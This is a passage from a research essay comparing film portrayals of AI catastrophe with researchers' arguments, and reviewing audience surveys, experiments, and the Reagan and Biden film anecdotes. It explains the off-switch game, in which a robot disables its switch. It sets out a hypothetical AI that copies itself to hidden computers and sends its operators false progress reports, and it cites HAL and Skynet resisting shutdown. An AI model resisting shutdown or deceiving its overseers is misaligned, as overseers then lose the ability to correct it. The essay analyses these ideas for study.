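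A better design would be to survey the same people before and after a wave of coverage and record what each had read or watched, to see whether those who saw the stories changed more than those who didn't. Even then, the coverage might not be the cause, because people who follow AI news differ from people who avoid it and may have been growing more worried anyway. To separate the effect of coverage from these differences, researchers could pay a random half of a large sample to follow AI news for several months and then compare the two halves. Such an experiment would also be closer to how people normally encounter the news.

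## What films and television show, compared with what researchers describe

In a count of 70 Western films from 1970 to 2020, AI threatened the whole of society in 15, fewer than its on-screen reputation suggests. In the other 55, it endangered a few individuals, needed rescuing from people, or became somebody's lover, child or friend. The best-known films about a global threat also differ from the researchers' argument in why the machine attacks, what it looks like, how long the fight lasts and who wins.

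### What the studies counted

In 2017 and 2018 Britain's Royal Society and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops on stories about AI. More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. The resulting report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), covers stories from the English-speaking West, with a focus on Britain, and isn't presented as a systematic review. According to the report, popular stories tend to give AI a human body and to make the future either wonderful or terrible. One researcher presented an analysis of over 100,000 film subtitles, which found that loss of control was also a common theme.

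Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, from the same Cambridge centre, reviewed 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
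| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Extinction belongs under "uprising", but it fits badly because Nick Bostrom's paperclip-making AI never turns against anyone. Categories like these list the kinds of story that exist without measuring how common each one is.

The scheme describes Western stories in English, as Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan acknowledge in *Scary Robots* (2019), a survey of the British public. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat, and notes that Japanese fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools.

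The count of 70 films comes from the German media scholar Nadine Hammele. She included only Western feature films in which an AI is a character in a recognisable future on Earth, and left out cyborgs and alien robots. Her book, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*, gives the total as 71, but the figures in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, an English summary by Kurpicz-Briki (2024), add up to 70. AI threatens people in 29 of these films, humans try to imprison, reprogram or destroy a sympathetic AI in 21, and the other 20 are about love, parenthood or friendship.

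Hammele also noticed that the threatening machines of the 1970s to the 1990s relied mostly on physical strength or toughness, and those of the 2010s on cunning, manipulation and networks, which is closer to what researchers fear. But she found that AI on screen almost always behaves like a person and stands for something else. A film about a robot that escapes from its owner may be about slavery, in which case its writer had little reason to get the engineering right.

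Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used software to group passages from the IMDb plot synopses of 113 films by similar vocabulary. The largest group, which they called "antagonist", contains 27% of the passages that the software could classify. This doesn't mean that AI is the enemy in 27% of the films, because longer synopses count for more and the group comes mainly from the Terminator series. The software separated passages about gunfights from those about politics more than it separated friendly machines from hostile ones. Typical words in the "antagonist" group include "door", "shoot", "gun" and "truck", while *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a computer takes over the world, falls into a different group, whose typical words include "president" and "soviet".

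*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the newsletter Stat Significant, covered far more films with a cruder method, using a model its author trained to read more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia. AI appears in almost 15% of mainstream films from this decade and is a villain about half the time, a share that has barely changed in seventy years. The article's joke is that AI on screen therefore has a roughly 50% chance of seeking "our annihilation", which is a mistake because many villainous machines try to kill only the people around them.

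Much less is known about television than about film. EDRi's *New report unravels AI narratives in sci-fi cinema and TV* (2024) presents a study by students in Warsaw that includes series, but the larger counts leave series out. The gap matters because a series has time to show people gradually losing control of their institutions, which is hard to do in a two-hour film.

### Motive, body, speed and ending

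The table sets the usual argument for extinction beside five films.

| | Why the AI does harm | What form it takes | How fast | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' argument | Its goal leaves out something people need | Software | Perhaps too fast to resist | Everyone dies |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | It puts the mission before the crew | A voice and a red camera lens | During one voyage | An astronaut disconnects it |
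| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | It prevents war by taking control | A huge computer complex | Soon after activation | The AI rules, and people live |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | It sees all people as a threat | A defence network with robot soldiers | Decades of war | People win the war |
| *WALL-E* (2008) | It obeys an outdated order | A ship's wheel with a red eye | Seven centuries | The captain switches it off |
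| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) | It wants to survive a nuclear war that it starts | Software | Days | The heroes trap it on a drive |

The motive that researchers complain about most is the one in *The Terminator*, where Skynet, a military computer, decides that humanity is the enemy. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet became self-aware, that its operators panicked and tried to switch it off, and that it responded by launching nuclear missiles. The attempted shutdown could have come from a paper on AI safety. But in the film, the danger begins when Skynet becomes self-aware, as if it had been safe before then.

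Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, considers machine consciousness a distraction in this debate. A chess program, for example, can beat its opponent without feeling anything. In NZ Herald's *Artificial intelligence*, an interview reprinted from The Times of London, Russell says the danger is a highly competent machine that pursues a fixed objective and ignores everything else people care about. He compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food and his family. Russell made the same point in a New York Times essay, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), where he rejected the plot about a robot that "becomes conscious and decides to hate humans".

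Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* argues similarly that an AI would do the same damage whether it acted from malice or took its instructions literally. A test for consciousness, if one existed, would therefore not identify the dangerous machines, although none of this rules out conscious ones.

HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001*, is much closer to Russell's machine. The astronauts plan to disconnect HAL, which would endanger the mission as HAL understands it, so HAL kills four of the five. The BBC calls this kind of AI misguided rather than evil. The match is imperfect because HAL's motives are ambiguous, as The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* (2024) points out, and viewers can also attribute the killings to a breakdown or to fear.

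The Royal Society's report gives several reasons why screenwriters prefer to give AI a body. People take themselves as the model of intelligence, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and film needs something to photograph. An actor can also show emotions that an audience recognises. The villain of *The Final Reckoning*, the Entity, shows the difficulty of doing without a body. It exists only as software, and Stat Significant's review complains that the characters spend scene after scene explaining what it is up to, and concludes that the Entity had nothing but a master plan.

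Giving the AI a body also makes the problem look smaller, since people can shoot a robot or drop it into molten steel. Software can run in many places at once, and an operator who destroys one copy may not know about the others.

*Colossus* gets the speed of a takeover roughly right. The United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons, and the computer soon discovers its Soviet counterpart and joins forces with it. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. By the time anyone organises resistance, the machines have almost won. Skynet also decides humanity's fate in an instant, but then fights survivors for decades with robot soldiers and tanks. A system intelligent enough to plan ahead would have good reason to avoid such a war by hiding its intentions until it could win quickly.

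None of the five films ends in extinction. *Colossus* comes closest. Its computer announces over the world's broadcasts that it is in charge and that people will learn to love it, which counts as an existential catastrophe even though the population survives. In *2001* and *WALL-E*, a person reaches the off switch and it works, a reassuring outcome that we can't rely on, according to the argument about shutdown.

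### The off switch, in a model and in a film

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (IEEE Spectrum, 2019), Russell argues against AI researchers who say that people could always just switch a dangerous machine off. His usual example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turned this into a small mathematical model. A robot with a human supervisor has a plan. It can carry out the plan immediately, which includes disabling the off switch, or propose the plan and wait while the supervisor decides whether to allow it or press the switch, or switch itself off. The robot tries to do whatever is best for the supervisor, and being off has a value of zero.

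Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the supervisor and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If the robot waits, and the supervisor always recognises and stops a bad plan, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot should leave the switch alone because it can learn from the supervisor's decision whether the plan is good.

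Now suppose the robot is certain that its plan is worth 10. Acting immediately gives 10, and so does waiting if the supervisor never makes a mistake. But if the supervisor wrongly presses the switch one time in twenty, waiting gives 9.5 on average, so the robot disables the switch. It does this even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival. If the robot is wrong about the plan, nobody can now correct it.

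Uncertainty does not always give the robot a reason to defer to its supervisor. If the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12*p* to the uncertain robot, which is better than 4 only when *p* is below one third. Sometimes the robot would be right to override the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. These results describe an idealised robot with three options, and do not show how likely any real AI system is to resist shutdown.

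A film of this needs a task with higher stakes than fetching coffee. Russell suggested an example to The Times in which people ask an AI to reverse ocean acidification. The beginning and end of the story below are his, and the steps between follow from his argument about the switch.

1. A government tells an AI system to make the oceans less acidic.
2. The system finds a chemical process that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Its instructions don't mention oxygen, so it ignores this cost.
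3. It predicts that people will switch it off if they find out, which would leave the oceans acidic.
4. It copies itself to computers that its operators don't know about, and sends them reassuring progress reports.
5. It runs the process. The oceans recover, and everyone suffocates.

This story is coherent but would make a poor script, because nobody in it is angry and most of the characters don't know they are in a conflict until they have lost. A studio would probably ask for a villain first. The easiest way to add one is a speech in which the machine tells the scientists that humanity has poisoned the seas and deserves to die. The speech changes the cause of the disaster from an incomplete instruction to the machine's malice. Viewers would learn that we shouldn't build machines that hate us, which any engineer could honestly say nobody is doing.

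Next, the writer needs someone or something to represent the machine on screen. The writer could give it a robot body, but then the hero can find and destroy it, and the hidden copies in step 4 complicate the plot. The writer could instead give the machine a human helper, as the *Mission: Impossible* films did with the Entity. The machine would remain software, but the audience would spend much of its time watching an ordinary human criminal.

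The fight also has to be even enough to be exciting. In step 4 the machine hides its plan so well that a hero would have nothing to do. A screenwriter has to make the machine overlook something, perhaps an old oxygen sensor that a stubborn junior scientist still reads by hand, and then send drones that keep missing. Russell describes no such contest. He writes that people could no more switch off a superintelligence than beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by "putting stones on the right squares", which is correct advice but doesn't help anyone win.

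In the ending, the scientist crawls through a tunnel and pulls the original switch seconds before the air runs out. This contradicts step 3, since a machine that predicted an attempt to switch it off would already have disabled the switch. But without this ending everyone would die, and a studio that hopes for a sequel needs survivors. Studios also tend to reuse endings that have worked before. The Royal Society's report quotes Lana Wachowski, co-director of *The Matrix*, as saying that "movies are green-lit based on past movies".

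A determined writer could avoid most of these changes. The villain could be an official who ignores the oxygen readings because the oceans are doing so well, so the machine's motive wouldn't have to change. The film could end when the scientists realise that the switch no longer works. *Colossus* ends almost as bleakly, and HAL is frightening with only a lens and a polite voice. But each choice makes the film harder to sell, and a blockbuster that made all of them would be very unusual.

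### Easy to picture, easy to dismiss

Some people who want the risk taken seriously find films useful. When the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction in 2023, its list of possible disasters included "enfeeblement", in which humanity becomes "completely dependent on machines". The Center compared this to Pixar's *WALL-E*, in which people have lived for generations on a spaceship where robots do everything for them, and they can barely stand up. For people who have seen the film, the comparison conveys the idea faster than an explanation of how institutions might lose the ability to run themselves.

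The comparison works because the Center took one mechanism from *WALL-E* rather than the whole plot. The film is still an odd match for a statement about extinction, since its humans are alive, fairly cheerful, and ready to start farming again at the end. It also contains a better illustration of misalignment that the Center did not use. The ship's autopilot fights the captain to obey an old order never to return to Earth, even after a living plant shows that the planet can support life again.

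Participants in the Royal Society workshop also thought familiar stories could be useful, since a researcher can begin with a film the audience knows and then explain where it goes wrong. Stephanie Hare, an AI ethics researcher, told the BBC that she uses *The Matrix* to start conversations with clients about deepfakes and misinformation, though she thought the extinction statement was irresponsible. Some workshop participants believed that fear could help too, and that alarming images of nuclear power had encouraged the people who worked on it to take safety seriously.

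Critics worry that films teach audiences the wrong mechanism, and that people who recognize a film as unrealistic then reject the researchers' argument too. Russell's article cites a major report in which a panel of AI researchers assured readers that, "unlike in the movies", no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon or probably even possible. Russell objects that the report gave no arguments or evidence for this. The reference to films made the claim more convincing without supporting it, because few readers want to defend the movies.

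Prospect's reviewer did something similar, moving from the "movie fantasies" of the Terminator series to Stephen Hawking's warning with the remark that "such disaster-mongering is not confined to Hollywood". The reviewer also discounted Hawking because he was not an expert on AI, but the comparison with films came first. Baum (2018), who thinks the danger is real, concedes that a machine takeover is a staple of science fiction and "easy enough to dismiss". Air Mail suggested in August 2026 that Hollywood may have lulled people into thinking of runaway AI as mere fiction, which would help explain why few listened to Russell before ChatGPT.

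Sceptics can also criticise the films more easily than the researchers' arguments. Steven Pinker writes that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, by assuming that clever robots would want to depose their masters. This is a fair criticism of Skynet, but it doesn't rebut the off-switch argument, in which the robot has no ambition beyond its task. Yann LeCun's objection about self-preservation doesn't rebut that argument either.

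Both sides can be right, depending on how people use the films. Comparing a specific failure to HAL or to the ship's autopilot conveys something true about fixed goals. The Royal Society's report calls a picture of a metal skeleton the image of choice for much of the British press. Such a picture beside an article on AI safety mainly conveys that the subject is science fiction.

Russell has tried to stop editors from doing this. He told the journalist Danny Fortson that he won't give an interview until the publication agrees "not to put a Terminator on it". Fortson found this a little ironic, since Russell was behind *Slaughterbots*, a frightening 2017 short film about swarms of tiny drones that hunt down students and politicians. But the drones in that film attack the people they were sent to kill, without becoming conscious or hating anyone.

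## Surveys and experiments on what fiction does to its audiences

Americans who watch a lot of science fiction are no more hostile to AI than those who watch little, once researchers control for other differences between the two groups. The few experiments with fiction have found small effects, or effects only on some viewers. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people watch a film about a deadly AI and then say how likely they think human extinction is. There is only indirect evidence that films frighten the public, as some people worry, or that they make a real danger look like fantasy, as others do.

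### Surveys of viewers

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. Respondents ticked everything on a list that they thought AI could do, and 228 (19%) ticked "take over the world". People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to tick it than people who didn't. They were more likely to believe that AI could replace jobs or run surveillance, but so were people who got information about it from the news.

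Nader and colleagues, from the University of Texas at Austin, also asked respondents whether entertainment media represent AI realistically. Of those who thought so, 24% believed that AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who disagreed. The paper reports this difference as significant (p = 0.005), but the counts published beside it give a p-value of about 0.19, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

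Even a solid result would not show which belief came first, because someone who already expects machines to take over has a reason to find *The Terminator* realistic. The list also covered what AI can do rather than what it will do, and people could survive a machine takeover.

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes a second American survey from 2020. Researchers interviewed 1,936 adults in March and 1,205 of them again six months later. Respondents said how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about technology. They also said whether they supported developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, and the researchers combined these answers into a scale from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly supportive).

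Watching science fiction did not on its own predict people's support in March or how that support changed by the autumn, but it seemed to matter in combination with other habits. The table shows the autumn support that the researchers' statistical model predicts for people with different habits.

| | Doesn't watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
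| Follows it regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed the news were unusually favourable to AI, and fans who often talked about technology were unusually hostile. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI at the time, made menacing film machines seem exaggerated. They also suggest that friends discuss menacing machines more than helpful ones, though the survey didn't ask what people talked about. The gaps in the table are large because the table compares people at the extremes. Across the whole sample, adding these combinations to the model only increased the variation in support it explained from 48.5% to 49.3%.

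The survey also treated all science fiction alike. A fan of *Star Trek*, which features the helpful android Data, counted the same as a fan of *The Terminator*. If one makes people like AI and the other makes them fear it, the two effects could cancel out.

Brewer and colleagues also asked respondents for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named the Terminator films or Skynet. Only 56 people, about 3%, mentioned AI ending or taking over the world. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely than others to mention a fictional machine, but no more likely to mention a danger. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention dangers and more likely to mention benefits.

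The British survey behind *Scary Robots* offers even less evidence about films. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented 1,078 people with eight statements, including that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". About 44% had come across this idea in the media or in conversation. On ten-point scales, 45% chose one of the three highest levels of concern and 30% chose one of the three highest levels of likelihood.

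The researchers didn't ask what people watched, so they can't tell whether people who came across the idea in a film were more worried than people who read about it in a newspaper. When respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter of the descriptions mentioned robots. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. Some of the others probably got their idea of a robot from a film without saying so.

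### Who chooses to watch

In the 2020 survey, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers thought we should do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch science fiction, according to the University of Delaware, where Brewer works. This unadjusted difference doesn't show that science fiction makes people like AI, because people choose what they watch, and someone who enjoys new technology may also enjoy films about it.

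Because people choose which films to watch, comparing viewers with non-viewers can even suggest the opposite of the films' real effect. In an invented example, enthusiasts rate their support for AI at 3 out of 4 and wary people rate theirs at 2. Watching films about killer robots lowers anyone's support by 0.3, but 80 of every 100 viewers are enthusiasts, compared with 20 of every 100 non-viewers. Viewers then average 0.8 × 2.7 + 0.2 × 1.7 = 2.5, which is higher than the non-viewers' average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, even though the films lowered every viewer's support.

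Fear of AI could also affect which films people watch. Someone worried about superintelligence might avoid *The Terminator*, or might watch every such film because of that worry. In the second case, viewers would report more fear than non-viewers in a survey, and the films would be blamed for a fear that came first.

Researchers try to address this by comparing people who are otherwise alike. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, education, income, politics, religious attendance, trust in scientific authority and reliance on technology. After these adjustments, frequent viewers were not significantly more supportive of AI, though the researchers used a different measure of support from the one behind the 67% and 55% figures. Interviewing people twice also helps, because researchers can then distinguish a change of mind from enthusiasm a fan already had. Unlike either method, random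 assignment can also remove differences that nobody measured, such as a childhood love of robots.

### Killer robots in a questionnaire

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran an experiment on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents complain that the phrase draws on fears from films. The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018) quotes the analyst Paul Scharre, who is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate" on these weapons.

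Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for a study they published in 2018 and summarised for the politics site Good Authority. Some respondents read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. Before giving their opinion of the weapons, half answered questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. The other half answered those questions afterwards.

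Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found the same for the phrase in an earlier test and concluded that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, whatever campaigners call them.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and among the most devoted fans the reminder strengthened this opposition. The reminder was assigned at random, so it probably did affect those fans, unless the result is a fluke of dividing the sample into smaller groups. The number of films people had seen was not assigned at random, so, as in any survey of viewers, something other than the films may explain the difference between fans and others. These results are consistent with the enthusiasm of fans in the Delaware survey, because someone can want more AI research and still object to a machine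 that decides whom to kill.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with pictures from films, which was part of the March 2020 survey and used the same 1,936 people. Some respondents saw a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villainous AI from an *Avengers* film. Others saw virtual assistants such as Alexa, friendly real robots or no pictures. Separately, the researchers varied the text. One version mentioned AI's benefits, another warned that it "could spell the end of humanity", a third included both statements, and a fourth included neither.

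The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they did when combined with the text. Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22 out of 4, among people who saw the film villains and read the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the virtual assistants and read about benefits. Because the two groups also read opposite texts, this gap of about half a point overstates the effect of the villain pictures. The combination of text and pictures explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

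The experiment by Bingaman and colleagues is weak support for Stuart Russell's objection to Terminator pictures beside articles on AI safety. Russell complains that the pictures make readers take the warnings less seriously. In the experiment, a Terminator picture together with a warning made people less favourable to AI, but Bingaman and colleagues asked only about support for AI, not whether people believed the warning. A reader could dislike AI more and also be less convinced that it might cause extinction.

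### A whole film in a laboratory

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, showed people entire films rather than a brief glimpse of a logo, though the robot in their study was friendly. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him, or a comedy about time travel with no robots in it. The students then answered questions about robots that care for elderly people, and answered most of the same questions again two weeks later.

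Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what such a robot would do, by one point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large after two weeks. Their willingness to use one was an estimated 0.16 points higher, but this difference was not significant. With so few students, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds.

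Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that the robots fitted their own values better, and those students were more willing to use one. But the researchers randomised only the film, so the later links are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire. Students who already liked robots may have given favourable answers throughout.

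If a film about a hostile AI worked the same way, viewers would leave with a vivid idea of a machine takeover, but their opinion of how likely it is would change little. However, Appel and colleagues warn that a story about dangerous technology might have more negative effects than theirs did.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. The experiments were not about AI, but the finding may still be relevant, since a film about AI could change what people think is acceptable in response to a threat without making the threat seem more probable.

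The studies with questions about the probability of an AI catastrophe used non-fiction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the effect of a talk, and Field gave experts essays and articles to read. A film experiment could use the same questions.

### What viewers do with the films

Recent interviews in Hungary offer one explanation for why films might have little effect on people's expectations. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT had become familiar. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student actually expected.

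Most of the disasters the students described came from science fiction. Many thought of *The Terminator* first, and about a third used a title as shorthand, including one who answered "Like the Matrix!" They found good futures much harder to describe and tended to offer brief hopes, such as better healthcare. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so the images had reached many people who didn't seek them out.

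Yet the students tended to think that milder versions of the films' problems might happen, rather than treating the films as forecasts. After watching clips from *Terminator 2*, one participant in the Texas researchers' focus groups thought doomsday was realistic, but expected it to come from an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another and turned the world to ash while trying to "optimize some product". That scenario is very close to Nick Bostrom's paperclip story and unlike what the participant had just watched.

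Vicsek and Pinter think the shortage of hopeful images could limit public debate, because people can't easily work towards a future they can't picture. Their interviews are better evidence of the shortage than of its cause. News, games and conversation also spread stories about dangerous machines, and good futures may be harder to describe whatever the subject, since a world where things go well has no obvious plot. The students they interviewed were also young, educated and from one city.

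### A well-studied film about another danger

Researchers know more about *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which sudden climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, surveyed just over 500 American adults after its release. Among those who had seen it, 83% were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. The gap remained when he accounted for differences such as political views, though people who were already worried may still have been more likely to see the film.

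An 11-point difference is large for one film, but only about one American adult in ten saw it in the cinema. Even if the film caused the whole difference, it would have raised national concern by only about one percentage point.

In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues surveyed cinema-goers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. The film left people more concerned about climate change, but they thought it less likely to cause extreme events, perhaps because the film's tidal wave and instant ice age made the whole idea seem far-fetched. The film would have looked like a success for climate campaigners if the researchers had measured only concern, and a failure if they had measured only perceived likelihood. A film about superintelligence could easily have a similarly mixed effect.

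Rachel Howell tested whether such effects last by surveying viewers of another climate film, *The Age of Stupid* (2009), before they saw it, straight afterwards and 10 to 14 weeks later. Their concern and motivation to act rose at first, but the increases had not lasted by the final survey. The study had no control group, and the viewers were already unusually interested in the climate.

Together these studies suggest a way to test a film about AI that would cost little compared with making one. Researchers could recruit several hundred people without mentioning AI and randomly assign them to watch either *Colossus: The Forbin Project* or a thriller of the same length with no intelligent machines. Everyone would estimate the chance that AI kills all humans by a given year, say how worried they are, and explain how they think it might happen, then answer the same questions again three months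 later. Russell and others fear that films teach viewers to expect a machine that hates people, and the explanations would show whether this film had done so.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

A film can also affect policy without changing public opinion, if someone who influences policy watches it. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter observes that scholars of international relations often assert a link between popular culture and policy but rarely examine it with observational data. The best-known examples involving AI concern two American presidents.

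In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes its effect on Ronald Reagan in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber war. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. A few days later, at a White House meeting about something else, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported back a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a federal policy for protecting computers and telecommunications.

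The film plausibly played a part, because officials have to answer a president's question. But Vessey could answer within a week because people in the government already knew about the problem. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that networked computers would be insecure. Jimmy Carter had signed a directive on protecting communications from foreign interception in 1977, and the Pentagon had set up a computer security centre at the National Security Agency in 1981.

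Events after the screening also added pressure. In the summer of 1983, the press reported that a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, the 414s, had broken into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and a cancer hospital. A congressional hearing that September included a clip from *WarGames* and testimony from one of the hackers. The directive came 15 months after the screening. The film may have sped up a policy that was already coming, but it's hard to argue that there would have been no policy without the film.

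The directive also dealt with only one of the film's two dangers. The teenager gets into the computer because its security is poor, but the war nearly starts because the computer can't tell a game from reality and keeps trying to win. Reagan's officials wrote a policy that covered intruders and secrets but not the machine's goals.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The story about Joe Biden comes from his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who told it to the Associated Press for an article published on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI. Reed said he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend. In the film, the Entity, the same AI as in *The Final Reckoning*, sinks a submarine and then manipulates the world's intelligence agencies. If Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, Reed said, he "saw plenty more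 to worry about".

The film is unlikely to have started the policy, because the White House was working on AI before the film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. It had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Biden had dropped in on a meeting with the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023 and met AI experts in San Francisco in June. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies and said it was already developing an executive order.

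Reed described Biden as already worried before he saw the film, and the same article mentions other things that had impressed or alarmed the president, including fake images of himself and software that can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Reed's account does not support stories that a Tom Cruise film gave the United States its AI policy.

The evidence is also weaker than for *WarGames*. Kaplan describes a question, an investigation and an answer, which shows how the film could have led to the directive. Reed described only a reaction, and an aide promoting a new policy has a reason to give reporters a memorable anecdote. The order was more than 100 pages long and covered discrimination, fraud, jobs and immigration as well as safety tests for the most powerful models. Once the administration's records are open, historians could compare drafts from before and after the weekend at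 Camp David to see whether anything changed.

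## How consultation works, and what advisers changed in earlier films

A science consultant is an expert who advises a film or television production, whether or not they are paid or credited. Consultants often correct dialogue and sets but seldom change the plot. They have the most influence when the director wants to hear objections and when correcting a mistake also improves the story.

Most research on consultants concerns sciences other than AI. Frank interviewed 14 consultants for *Reel Reality* (2003), ten of whom had worked on fiction such as *Apollo 13*, *Twister* and *The X-Files*. David Kirby, who studies science communication, used interviews and archives for his book *Lab Coats in Hollywood* (2011). The evidence on films about AI comes mostly from interviews with a few advisers and directors.

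### Finding an expert

Filmmakers who need an expert on space or storms can go to an established institution. The makers of *Armageddon* went to NASA, and those of *Twister* went to the National Severe Storms Laboratory. AI has no single institution like these, so a filmmaker's own reading and contacts matter more. Alex Garland found an adviser for *Ex Machina* by writing to someone whose book he had read. The biologist Anne Simon advised *The X-Files* because its creator, Chris Carter, was a friend of her mother.

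One producer told Frank that she searches scientific journals for people in the right field and then contacts them. Some find the idea frivolous. She looks for people who are "comfortable using their imagination", which tends to favour experts who like the project. One scientist told a studio that the premise of *Space Cowboys* was "kind of dumb", and the studio made the film with a different consultant. An AI researcher who objects to a script's premise could lose the job in the same way.

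Since late 2008, filmmakers have also been able to find experts through the Science and Entertainment Exchange, a programme of the US National Academy of Sciences. They can do this at any stage of a project, and the service is free because donors pay for it, according to the Exchange's *Request a Technical Consult*. The Exchange also runs panels, tours and social events where scientists and filmmakers can meet before either needs the other's help.

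The Science & Entertainment Exchange has arranged more than 4,000 consultations. That total doesn't show how many scripts changed, since a consultation can be anything from a quick fact check to a special briefing. The programme is open about wanting to influence audiences, and says it uses entertainment to deliver "sometimes subtle, but nevertheless powerful, messages about science".

But the programme does not insist on accuracy. National Academy of Sciences slides about it include the reminder "We are not the accuracy police!" The slides also mention the Harvard Alcohol Project, which in 1988 began asking television writers to include designated drivers in their shows. That campaign needed only a line or two of dialogue, but a warning about AI that depends on why the machine acts as it does would usually need more.

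### From research interviews to the press tour

Some filmmakers interview researchers before they have a script, as the actor and director Joseph Gordon-Levitt has done more recently. The writer hasn't committed to a plot at that stage, so an expert can help decide what the story is about, though the filmmaker might not use the expert's answers.

Stanley Kubrick's staff interviewed the anthropologist Margaret Mead before he made *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She saw no evidence that aliens had visited Earth, doubted that they had influenced human evolution, and thought scientists should be open about their discoveries. In the film, aliens visit Earth and set off human evolution, and officials keep the evidence secret. Frank, who describes the interview from a record in Mead's papers, found that the interviewer kept pressing her when her answers didn't suit the film. Kubrick also filmed scientists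 for a documentary prologue that he later cut, so the interviewer may have wanted a good quotation more than advice.

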